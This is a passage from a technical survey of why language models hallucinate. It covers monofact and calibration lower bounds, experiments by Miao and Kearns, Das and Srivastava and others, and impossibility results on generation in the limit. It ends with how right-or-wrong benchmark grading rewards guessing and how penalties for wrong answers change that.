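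Facts that change after training can cause errors even when the prompt resembles the training data. When a country elects a new president, the old answer to "Who is the president?" moves from the valid set to the error set. The model's error rate rises by the probability it gives to the old answer, minus any probability it already gave to the new one.

In the noise bounds, η rises when true training statements become false, even though the data have not changed. Statements naming a president are widely repeated, so they lie above the threshold, where falsehoods do not raise the guarantee from Theorem 1. Meanwhile, δ can remain small because it compares the model with its training distribution, not with the current world. A model can therefore be well calibrated by this measure and still be confidently wrong about everything that has changed since its training data were collected.

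## Experiments that test the predictions

The lower bounds are theorems, so no experiment can refute them. Suppose someone measured a singleton rate of 0.20, a calibration gap of 0.03 and an error rate of 0.12 for birthdays in a very large sample. The bound would be about 0.16, above the measured error rate, so either one of the measurements was wrong or one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold. For example, the model might have inferred some birthdays from other facts, or two wordings of the same fact might have been counted as separate singletons.

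Experiments can still show whether the bounds matter in practice. The bounds would matter little if δ were usually as large as the singleton rate, because the guaranteed minimum error rate would then be zero. They would also explain little if error rates hardly changed with the singleton rate, or were always many times higher than the bound.

### What a full test needs

A direct test of the bound for arbitrary facts has five requirements:

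- Access to the training data, including how often the developers repeated each source.
- A count of singletons that treats different wordings of a fact as one item.
- An estimate of δ for that type of fact, using fresh texts from the training distribution.
- A reliable way to judge whether each answer is true.
- Answers sampled from the base model according to its own probabilities, not only its most probable answers.

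A test of Theorem 1 could measure err_iiv instead of counting singletons, by checking how well the model's probabilities separate true answers from random wrong ones. It would still require the base model's probabilities and true answers drawn from the training distribution.

Closed models fail most of these requirements because their developers rarely release the training data or the base model. Researchers can use a public corpus as a stand-in, as *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) did in testing 32 models on 1,094 questions about rarely mentioned knowledge. The paper warns that the frequencies in its corpus may not match those in any particular model's training data, and that its findings are therefore only associations. This mismatch is a bigger problem for singletons than for common facts, because a fact with ten thousand mentions in one web corpus is probably common in another, but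 a fact with one mention could easily have none or five.

### Controlling the monofact rate

Miao and Kearns (2025) avoided these problems by building the training data themselves. Their paper, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, examines Kalai and Vempala's 2024 theorem, under which the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration, less two terms that are usually small. *PNAS* published a revised version in February 2026 and lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

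The simplest experiments used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these facts and then generated 10,000 statements. A statement counted as a hallucination if it was absent from the full set of facts, so true statements missing from the training data did not count.

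Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate by copying each fact a random number of times and drawing the training examples at random from all the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few can be very large. The monofact rate is low when a few facts have a huge number of copies, because most draws repeat a fact. It rises as the copies are spread more evenly, until nearly every draw is new.

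The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the monofact rate went from 0% to 100%. The monofact rate has a coefficient of 1 in the theorem, so a slope of one half is possible only if miscalibration also grows. At a monofact rate of 100%, a hallucination rate of 50% requires miscalibration of at least about 50%, ignoring the small terms. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate. A model would behave like this if half its outputs repeated its training sample, because the true distribution gives that sample very little probability when nearly every draw is new.

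They then fine-tuned four pretrained transformers: the small and large versions of T5 and the medium and large versions of GPT-2. The training texts came from 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, hometown and employer, written in several wordings. They varied the monofact rate from 15.5% to 99.8% while holding the number of training examples fixed. Models trained on data with fewer monofacts learned faster, hallucinated less and answered direct questions more accurately.

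These experiments test a correlation rather than the inequality itself. Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and every true fact, so they could have compared each model's hallucination rate with its bound, but they say they treated the bound as a guide and did not strictly check it. If the hallucination rate had stayed the same at every monofact rate, with no change in miscalibration, that would have counted against the theory's relevance.

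The correlation also has an alternative explanation. With a fixed number of examples, a lower monofact rate means fewer different facts and more repetitions of each. Models need several exposures to learn a fact, so they should make fewer errors on such data even if missing facts played no part. The bigram models are also limited because they predict each item from only the one before it. If a director made both a comedy and a thriller, such a model can finish the entry for the comedy with the thriller's genre. Like the trigram model's errors in the earlier example, this error is caused by a poor model. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer contexts hallucinated less but showed the same general relationship.

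They also warn against reading the bound as an equality. When they tried to fit exact coefficients for the monofact rate and miscalibration, the values varied considerably with model type, capacity and data. A developer therefore cannot calculate a model's hallucination rate by subtracting the miscalibration from a monofact rate of, for example, 20%.

### Repeating some of the training examples

Under the 2024 theorem, a model can hallucinate much less than its monofact rate only if it is miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns tried to cause miscalibration by repeating some of the training examples, which makes a model overconfident about them. Because repetition adds no new facts, the missing mass stays the same, so they kept using the monofact rate of the original sample.

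In the bigram models, the researchers added one extra count for every pair of neighbouring items in the chosen examples. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the sample, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was largest when the monofact rate was high. Repeating the whole sample had no such effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the T5-small experiment, the model trained normally for two thirds of the run, on data with a monofact rate of about 28%, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The error rate on direct questions stayed about where it had been before the repetition. In the comparison run without repetition, that error rate kept slowly falling while hallucination remained high. Repetition therefore kept the model from gaining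 the accuracy that ordinary training would have added.

The best timing differed between the two kinds of model:

| Models | Repetition at the start | Repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination |
| GPT-2 medium and large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models. GPT-2 has the same basic design as most current language models, so its 8–10% reduction is a better guide to how the method might work on them than the headline figure of 40%.

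Repetition also requires more computation. Miao and Kearns report that hallucination fell by up to 38% with 1.5 times the baseline computation, while miscalibration rose by as much as 17%. With 2.5 times the baseline computation, hallucination fell by up to 62%. They caution that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could weaken its ability to learn general rules. They chose the repeated examples at random, and suspect that repeating monofacts would work better.

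The intervention is a weak test of the theorem because almost any outcome would have been compatible with it. Higher miscalibration lowers only the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate, so the theorem allows both the fall in hallucination in T5 and the rise in GPT-2. The result would have counted against the theorem only if the hallucination rate had been below the monofact rate minus miscalibration by more than the small terms.

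Miao and Kearns also propose a version of the bound for cases where the true distribution is unknown. It groups statements by the probability the model assigns them and replaces miscalibration with √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the groups' shares of the training sample and their shares of the model's output. As stated, this version is false for a model that only repeats its training sample. That model never hallucinates, but its output matches the sample exactly, so the divergence is zero and the formula gives a minimum hallucination rate close to the monofact rate.

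The error arises because the proof relies on an inequality for groups fixed in advance, while a trained model's groups depend on the sample. Measuring the frequencies on fresh texts would fix this. The miscalibration figures in the experiments use the exact definition and the known distribution, so the error does not affect them.

### Does new text mean false text?

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava also tested the link between innovation and hallucination. They began by repeating the bigram experiment with Miao and Kearns's invented biographies and with models that look back one to four items. They counted an output as an innovation if it was absent from the training sample, and as a hallucination if it was also absent from the full dataset. The two rates were exactly equal, so no model produced a true biography it had not seen. Das and Srivastava note that this might have been expected,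 since nothing in a person's name indicates their employer.

Their main experiment used a public set of customer reviews. After they removed punctuation, capital letters and reviews of more than 20 words, 2,350 different reviews remained, with a vocabulary of 3,722 words. They trained n-gram models, which choose each word based on the previous n − 1 words, for every n from 2 to 7. A person judged whether each of about 900 generated texts could be a review. Four large language models answered a similar question, "Is the following text a review?", with a 1 or a 0.

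For all five judges, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate across the six models. The result was similar when an output counted as new only if it differed in meaning from every training review, as measured by a separate language model.

With this question, the judges were checking whether the text was coherent and belonged to the right genre, not whether it was true. "The battery lasts all day" counts as a review even if the battery lasts an hour, while "great phone but the of waste" does not, though it makes no false claim. This fits the formal framework, in which a text is a fact if the source could have produced it. But in the terms used by Kalai and colleagues, the failures are mostly nonsense, and few would count as hallucinations.

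Some of the agreement also follows from the experiment's design. A copied training review always counts as valid, so the hallucination rate can exceed the innovation rate only if the judges make mistakes. N-gram models with a longer context copy more, which lowers both rates. The judges' rejection of most of the new texts is the informative part of the result.

That is more a fact about n-gram models than about novelty. A modern chatbot can write thousands of kettle reviews that appear nowhere in its training data, and nearly all of them would pass as reviews. Its innovation rate would be close to 100% and its hallucination rate, by this measure, close to zero. The monofact bound covers only arbitrary facts, and the style of a review follows a learnable pattern. The experiment therefore shows a correlation in weak models, and Das and Srivastava acknowledge that it is unclear whether it holds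 for modern ones.

### Singletons and scientific discoveries

A true statement that is absent from the training data also belongs to the missing mass. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* to turn the monofact bound into a prediction about discoveries. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that are more plausible than random guesses but still uncertain. If each of these has a 10% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will produce about nine hallucinations for every discovery. If the chance is 50%, it will produce one hallucination for every discovery.

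They derive upper and lower bounds on discovery, both of which rise with the monofact rate when calibration stays the same. To test this, they fine-tuned two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on two tasks. In one, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the elements hidden, and had to name the exact material. It was trained on materials from the November 2024 version of a database and tested on materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the other, the model had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

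Uzunoglu and colleagues built training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. On both tasks, discoveries became more common as the monofact rate rose. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right answer in 21.3% of cases at a rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1.

To test whether discoveries increased with the monofact rate only because the training sets were more varied, the researchers also built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. When the researchers trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration error grew with the monofact rate and the rise in discoveries disappeared, as the bounds would suggest.

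The effect on hallucination depended on where the test materials came from. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations increased with the monofact rate. On the 2025 materials, discoveries increased but hallucinations decreased. There, 98–99% of the outputs were new at every monofact rate, so only the number of correct new outputs could change. The chemical make-up of the 2025 materials was also quite different, and 72% of them used a combination of elements absent from the training data.

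The theorem concerns questions from the training distribution, so the fall in hallucination does not contradict it. The fall does mean that a high monofact rate does not reliably predict errors once the questions change. If hallucinations had not increased on the 2024 materials, with calibration unchanged, that would have been evidence against the theory's relevance.

The study is still a loose test of the original bound. Uzunoglu and colleagues define a monofact as a combination of elements that appears once, not a fact that appears once. A training set with two different materials for each combination therefore has a monofact rate of zero, even though no material is repeated. They also selected examples to reach each target rate, whereas the Good–Turing argument requires random draws. Finally, they count any answer other than the recorded material as a failure, even if another material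 would have met the same requirements, so some of the "hallucinations" may be correct.

### Fact frequency in open training corpora

A few developers publish both their models and the full training data, so researchers can test how a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appeared in training.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They searched the models' training data for the names of people, places and other entities, and wrote multiple-choice questions about very common entities and about entities that appeared exactly once. They also wrote questions about events that happened after the models were released.

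| Model | Common entities | Entities seen once | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion parameters | 87.7% | 60.9% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion parameters | 92.2% | 68.2% | 44% |

Guessing would give about 25%, so the models had learned something from a single appearance, though they may have answered some questions by elimination. The figures for later events are probably too low, because the researchers kept only questions that all three models had failed in open-ended form.

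These numbers do not test the inequality, because Ye and colleagues did not calculate a singleton rate or δ, and they tested models that had already been through post-training. The gap between common and rare entities also does not follow from the singleton bound, because errors on entities seen once are failures to learn or recall, not missing data.

Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the 7-billion-parameter model's internal activations to predict whether its answers were right. On entities seen once, the classifier scored 84 out of 100, while the model's accuracy was 54%. These scores measure different things, but a classifier that uses more than the model's output probabilities may have a lower error than err_iiv.

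Other studies of open corpora find the same general relationship. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined checkpoints of an OLMo model and found that, from early in training, the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether the model recalled it. This is a correlation, and common facts may be easier to recall for other reasons. *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone did not determine which facts a model learned or forgot. For example, its 1-billion-parameter model was more accurate when the training text named the entities explicitly.

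That finding also shows how hard it is to count singletons. *From Data to Knowledge* counts a fact whenever both of its entities appear in the same sentence, so a sentence with "Boeing 747" and "Boeing Commercial Airplanes" counts as stating who makes the plane. This method wrongly counts sentences that mention both entities for some other reason, and it misses facts stated across two sentences. Such mistakes barely matter for a fact with a thousand mentions, but a single mistake changes a singleton's count from one to zero or two.

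Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about cause and effect in *Hubble* because they randomly assigned how often each item appeared in the training data. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, into which they had inserted invented biographies, quiz questions and other material. Each item appeared between 0 and 256 times. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on one set of factual questions.

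The larger model needed fewer copies to remember an item, and both models remembered items less well at the same number of copies when the rest of the corpus was larger. Material inserted only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, while material inserted in the last quarter was remembered better than material spread throughout. The number of exposures a model needs, called m in the earlier discussion of learning, therefore depends on corpus size and timing. A larger corpus can reduce the missing mass while making the model forget more of the rare facts it has seen.

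The simplest reading of the bound assumes that models learn every fact in their sample. These results show that the assumption is false for rare facts, but the inequality does not depend on it.

*Forking* (2026) also tests whether Good–Turing estimates work on real text, where examples are not independent draws. It compared the estimated and actual shares of continuations that were new after a given short sequence. For two kinds of sequence seen once in training, the estimates were 0.699 and 0.669, while the measured shares were 0.790 and 0.780. The estimates were also somewhat too low for more common sequences. If the same held for facts, a singleton count would understate the missing mass, and the resulting lower bound would be too low rather than too high. A large overestimate would have been more damaging to the theory, but results for word sequences may not carry over to facts.

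The *Hubble* models nearly meet the requirements for a full test. Their training data and parameters are public, they have had no post-training, and the invented biographies include birth dates whose true values and exact frequencies are known. A researcher could ask a model for each person's birth date, add up the probabilities of different wordings of each date, and weight people by how often they appeared in training. People who never appeared in training would need an assumed weight, since they stand in for the missing mass. The researcher could then calculate err, err_iiv and δ for the same questions and see how much of the model's error the bound accounts for.

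## How a model can avoid the bound

Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It needs only a database of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. The system answers any question that either one covers and responds "I don't know" (IDK) to everything else. If the database contains no mistakes, the error rate is zero.

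Theorem 1 still holds for this system because, as with model C, a large calibration gap cancels out the classifier's errors. If the database and the calculator cover 5% of the prompts in the training distribution, and the training text contains no abstentions, δ and 2 · err_iiv are both 0.95.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues limit their claim of inevitability to base models, and strictly speaking it applies only to calibrated ones. Ha (2025), in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, a TechCrunch report on the paper, omitted this limit and described hallucination as a challenge that "will never be completely eliminated". But in OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues list the inevitability of hallucination as a misconception, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

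The summary says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but this doesn't mean a model has to make errors. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and abstains on the rest has an accuracy of 70% and an error rate of zero. Vempala went further in his talk, saying that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

A calibrated model that has to produce facts it could not have learned will get some of them wrong, but the headlines are wrong to extend this to language models in general.

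### Giving up calibration is not enough

As model B showed, a miscalibrated model can still make errors. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava look for a condition that forces errors whether or not the model is calibrated.

In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model produces statements without a prompt. At most F of the possible statements are true. The training sample contains only true statements, and U is the set of statements absent from it. Given the sample, every statement in U is equally likely to be true. The model's output distribution, g, may depend on the sample in any way. Its innovation rate, g(U), is the probability that the model produces a statement in U.

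Their main bound on the rate of hallucination holds for any γ between F/|U| and 1. With probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U) · (1 − F/(γ|U|))

The proof first bounds the average:

1. Let q be the probability that a given unseen statement is true. The expected number of true statements in U is q|U|. This cannot exceed F, so q is at most F/|U|.
2. The sample determines the model, so the model's probabilities carry no further information about which unseen statements are true. On average, the probability it gives to true statements in U is the sum of g(y) · q over all y in U, which equals q · g(U) and is at most g(U) · F/|U|.
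3. Every other statement in U is false. The average hallucination rate is therefore at least g(U) · (1 − F/|U|).

Markov's inequality turns this into a guarantee for a single case. With probability at least 1 − γ, the probability given to unseen truths is at most 1/γ times its average, so F/|U| becomes F/(γ|U|).

Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, and γ is 0.01. On average, at most 0.1% of the model's new statements are true. With 99% probability, at most 10% are true, so the hallucination rate is at least 0.9 · g(U). A model that produces new statements 30% of the time then hallucinates at least 27% of the time, however it distributes its probability among them.

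At 99.9% confidence, this formula guarantees nothing. Das and Srivastava have a second bound for that case. With probability at least 1 − F/|U|,

hallucination rate ≥ g(U)/(F + 1)

The proof has two cases, depending on the highest probability the model gives to any unseen statement. If that probability is at most g(U)/(F + 1), the true statements in U, of which there are at most F, leave at least g(U)/(F + 1) for false ones. If it is higher, that one statement is enough to satisfy the bound as long as it is false, and it is true with probability at most F/|U|. In the example, the hallucination rate is therefore at least g(U)/1,001 with 99.9% probability. For a model that generates unseen statements 30% of the time, this minimum is only 0.03%.

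Das and Srivastava also connect innovation to the missing mass, p(U), by proving that g(U) is at least p(U)/(F + 1) minus the model's miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore innovate if the sample is missing anything, but the guaranteed amount is tiny. With a missing mass of 0.3 and 1,000 true statements, a miscalibration of 0.0003 reduces the guarantee to zero. For a calibrated model, the bounds of Kalai and Vempala and of Kalai and colleagues are much more informative about the actual rate when their assumptions hold.

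The innovation rate is much easier to measure than the missing mass or miscalibration, since a developer only has to check how many of a model's outputs are absent from the training data. But the rate predicts hallucination only if a new statement is very unlikely to be true.

### Abstentions, patterns and paraphrases

That assumption fails for abstentions. If "I don't know" appears in the training sample, a model that repeats it is not generating a new statement. If it does not appear, it belongs to U but, unlike the other statements in U, is certain to be valid. In either case, a model can abstain any number of times without being wrong, which is how Model C avoids all errors.

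The assumption also fails for anything that follows a learnable rule. A model that has learned how to compare numbers could always produce comparisons that weren't in its training data and never make a mistake. The assumption fails for new sentences that restate a known fact too, unless all wordings of a fact count as the same statement.

Das and Srivastava also allow some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, by a factor of up to r relative to the average. The first bound then becomes

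hallucination rate ≥ g(U) · (1 − rF/(γ|U|))

In the example, the guarantee at 99% confidence vanishes when r reaches 10. The average hallucination rate would still be at least 0.99 · g(U). But a statement that follows with certainty from a learned rule is at least 1,000 times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and with r that large, the bound on the average vanishes too.

Under the innovation theorems, a model can therefore avoid errors either by not going beyond its data or by going beyond them only where it has some information about what is true. People want the second from a language model, but to study facts like birthdays, the framework assumes that the model has no such information.

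### Validity and breadth

The learner that Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe in *Language Generation in the Limit* eventually produces only valid new strings, and so avoids hallucination, whichever language on its list of candidates is the true one.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes their algorithm. At every step, it discards the candidates that conflict with the examples so far and arranges some of the rest in a chain, each contained in the one before. It then outputs an unseen string from the last language in the chain so far. After enough examples, the true language is in the chain and every later language is a subset of it, so the output is valid even though the algorithm never identifies the true language. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) note in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that if the list of candidates is finite, a different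 algorithm succeeds after a fixed number of distinct examples.

The algorithm gives up breadth, the ability to produce every valid string. It moves to ever smaller languages to avoid invalid strings, so it may stop producing most of the strings in the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this loss was necessary.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that a generator usually cannot have both consistency and breadth. In the paper's setting, the examples are independent random draws from a distribution that covers the whole true language. A generator is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid, or anything already in the sample, shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string approaches one.

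A simple example, which is not from their paper, illustrates the conflict. Suppose the valid strings are either all the positive whole numbers or all of them except one, and 17 has not come up in a thousand examples. A learner cannot tell whether 17 is invalid or just rare. Including it risks an error, and leaving it out risks losing a valid output. The learner could eventually avoid errors by producing only numbers larger than its sample size, since the sample size will eventually exceed the missing number. But then it would lose any smaller valid numbers that had not yet come up.

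Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no generator can be both consistent and broad for any list on which identifying the true language is impossible, which includes most lists of interest. The proof requires that a computer can always determine whether the generator can produce a given string, which is true of any model that generates text one token at a time. If a generator had exactly the right set of outputs, one could identify the true language by testing which strings the generator can produce and comparing them with each candidate. If breadth is not required, a consistent generator exists for every countable list, and its probability of failure falls exponentially with the sample size.

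Kalavasis and colleagues also consider a slightly weaker demand, which lets a generator leave out a finite number of valid strings as long as the set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. Such generators are impossible for the same lists.

Cross-entropy training strongly favours breadth, because a model that assigns zero probability to any text p can produce has infinite expected loss. Kalai and Vempala's theorem and that of Kalavasis and colleagues describe a similar conflict between matching the data and avoiding errors, but only the first puts a lower bound on the error rate. Kalavasis and colleagues count a generator as inconsistent if it can produce even one invalid string, however rarely. Their theorem therefore rules out perfection but allows an error rate too small for anyone to notice.

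### Worst cases and computability

*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) also proves an impossibility result that does not assume calibration. Even error-free training data alone cannot guarantee a model that does not hallucinate. The learner also needs correct prior assumptions about which sets of facts are possible, for example that the true set belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension. A model that only repeats its training sample makes no errors, so a theorem of this kind has to require some output beyond the sample.

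This fits the earlier contrast between birthdays and arithmetic. However, the result concerns the worst case over possible sets of facts, so unlike the singleton rate, it does not predict a model's error rate on a particular corpus.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses an argument from computability theory that involves no training distribution. It treats a model as a computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a function that assigns each question its correct answer. Any other answer counts as a hallucination.

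The proof is by diagonalisation, which logicians use to show that some problems have no general solution. It numbers all the models in some family, and all possible questions, from 1 upward. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 7 is then wrong on question 7 and every later question. In the same way, every model in the family is wrong on infinitely many questions.

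The argument is valid, but it defines the truth as a function constructed to defeat the models. It also counts abstaining with "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it does not conflict with the error-free database of Kalai and colleagues. That database would be hallucinating under the argument's definition whenever it declined a question.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still make errors extremely rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and each later question half as often as the one before. A model that is wrong on every question from the 40th onwards makes an error about twice in a trillion questions. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) make this point in general form in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and conclude that the computability argument cannot explain the hallucinations people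 see in practice. Their point does not affect the statistical bounds, which concern a fixed sample.

### What feedback can add

The statistical impossibility results above all concern learners that see only valid examples. In the example with whole numbers, telling the learner that 17 is invalid would resolve the question immediately. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that also sees examples labelled as invalid can achieve both consistency and breadth for every countable list of languages. They suggest that feedback during post-training could provide this information.

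In 2018, Hanneke, Kalai and colleagues studied a learner that gets feedback from an oracle on whether its outputs are valid. The learner aims to fit the valid examples as well as possible while almost never producing anything the oracle would reject. According to Kalai and colleagues, the method needs a reasonable amount of data but is not computationally efficient. The result shows that the statistical obstacle can be removed, but it does not provide a practical way to train a large model.

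For arbitrary facts, feedback should mainly teach a model when to abstain, and teach it few new facts. Suppose a person checks a model's guesses at a stranger's birthday one date at a time. Finding the right date would take about 180 checks on average and would reveal nothing about anyone else's birthday. But if the model can detect that it has no memory of a person, a few thousand rejected guesses could teach it to abstain about all such people. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activations contain signals about whether an answer is accurate.

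Current post-training provides feedback in several ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Other methods use an AI model as the judge or train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A base model learns these repeated falsehoods from its data, so correcting one can fix many answers.

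Teaching a model new facts by fine-tuning is less reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first but increased it later.

### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model access to documents while it answers, usually through a search engine or database. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and the retrieval system as one learner whose sample includes everything available to either. The missing mass falls by the amount the added documents cover, but the combined system can still hallucinate if it produces statements found in neither the training data nor the documents.

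In the birthday world, if a search finds the right date for half of the unseen people and model A guesses for the rest, its error rate falls from 0.2992 to 0.1496. Better search would lower it further. But if the system abstained whenever a search failed, the error rate would drop to zero without any improvement in search.

Real searches also return false or irrelevant pages, and a model may misread a correct one. Kalai and colleagues add that search does not help with errors such as miscounting the letters in a word, since the prompt already contains all the information needed. Their main reason for doubting that search will solve the problem is that when a search finds nothing, a model still does better by guessing if developers judge it only by how many questions it gets right.

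### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The theory of pretraining explains why a base model makes errors, but not why they persist through post-training, when developers could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of these errors largely to the benchmarks developers use to compare models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Observation 1 of the 2025 paper states that, under any such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being correct. This is because an abstention always scores zero, while at least one answer has some chance of being correct and therefore an expected score above zero.

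Guessing an unseen birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. On a test with a thousand such questions, a model that always guesses would get about three right and 997 wrong on average, so it ranks above a model that always abstains, which gets none right and none wrong.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for expert science questions, SWE-bench for software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Several benchmarks use a language model to judge whether answers are correct. This judge may sometimes accept a wrong answer, which makes guessing even more rewarding.

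Kalai and colleagues argue that adding another hallucination benchmark would change little, because a model that abstained honestly would still score lower on all the others. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are graded.

This argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score. Whether it explains how actual models behave depends on how closely training follows the benchmarks, which is harder to establish from outside a company. Developers compete on published scores and often use automatically graded questions in reinforcement learning, where the same arithmetic applies directly to the model's reward. But users may also prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, and training on human preferences could then encourage guessing even if every benchmark changed.

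### A penalty that makes honesty pay

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, IDK earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) · λ

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set λ/(1 + λ) equal to t and solve for λ:

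λ = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds. A target of zero is equivalent to ordinary right-or-wrong grading. For a birthday the model has never seen, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes IDK the better response.

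Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues cite Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. For language models, they also propose stating the penalty in the question and adopting it in established benchmarks, not only in specialised tests of hallucination.

Stating the penalty matters because how often a model should abstain depends on the use. A wrong guess in a pub quiz does little harm, but a wrong drug dose can kill someone. If a benchmark doesn't state its penalty, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each look better, depending on the penalty the designers chose. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can test it by comparing how often a model is right and wrong at different penalties,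 without asking the model to state a probability.

A model can be behaviourally calibrated without being calibrated in the base model's sense, which means producing each answer as often as that answer is likely to be right. If a model has 90% confidence in an answer about someone's country of birth, it can give that answer every time when the confidence target is 0.75 and abstain every time when the target is 0.95. In both cases δ may be large, so the lower bound no longer applies.

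The example also shows that abstaining means giving up some correct answers. With a target of 0.75, the model is wrong about 10% of such people. With a target of 0.95, it makes no errors about them, but 90% of the answers it withholds would have been right. Birthdays are an easier case because a model either remembers the date or has almost no chance of guessing it. To reach an error rate of exactly zero on ordinary questions, a model would have to answer only when it was certain and never be wrong when it was certain.

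The penalty is also only as effective as the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a set of answers of which only 70% are right, as can happen after post-training. At a target of 0.9, it would answer all of them and lose an average of 2 points per question. The negative score would at least reveal the overconfidence, which an accuracy of 70% alone would not.

### The *Nature* paper and open rubrics

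The version that *Nature* published in April 2026 puts this argument in its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai had argued for new grading in a lecture at MIT the month before. According to the students' notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), he called a scoring rule an "open rubric" if it is stated in the prompt and a "closed rubric" if it is not.

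Some evaluations already use scores other than plain accuracy. In 2026, Anthropic used a net score that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for an abstention. This corresponds to a target of 0.5 in the formula above. Kalai objected that the score still encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than half sure and treats all errors as equally serious.

The lecture included an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It tested a simple way to reduce hallucination. The system asks the model each question twice and returns the first answer if the two agree, or IDK if they don't.

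In the birthday world, this check would cut model A's error rate from 0.2992 to about 0.0008, since its two random guesses about an unseen person agree only once in 365 attempts. Its calibration gap would rise from zero to 0.2992, because it would now abstain where the training text gives a date. The check would not reduce model B's errors, because model B gives the same wrong date both times.

On SimpleQA, the check made the four models abstain more and hallucinate less, but lowered their accuracy. It lowered their scores under a closed rubric and raised them under an open one. Horokh and Rizzo also report that all four models abstained more often when the prompt stated that abstaining would earn partial credit.

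This last result suggests that some of the guessing depends on how the models interpret the task, since they could abstain more without further training. It does not show that right-or-wrong benchmarks caused the guessing. The improved score under the open rubric is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because a rule that rewards abstention will favour a method that increases it. The useful finding is that the check removed enough wrong answers to make up for the right ones it lost.

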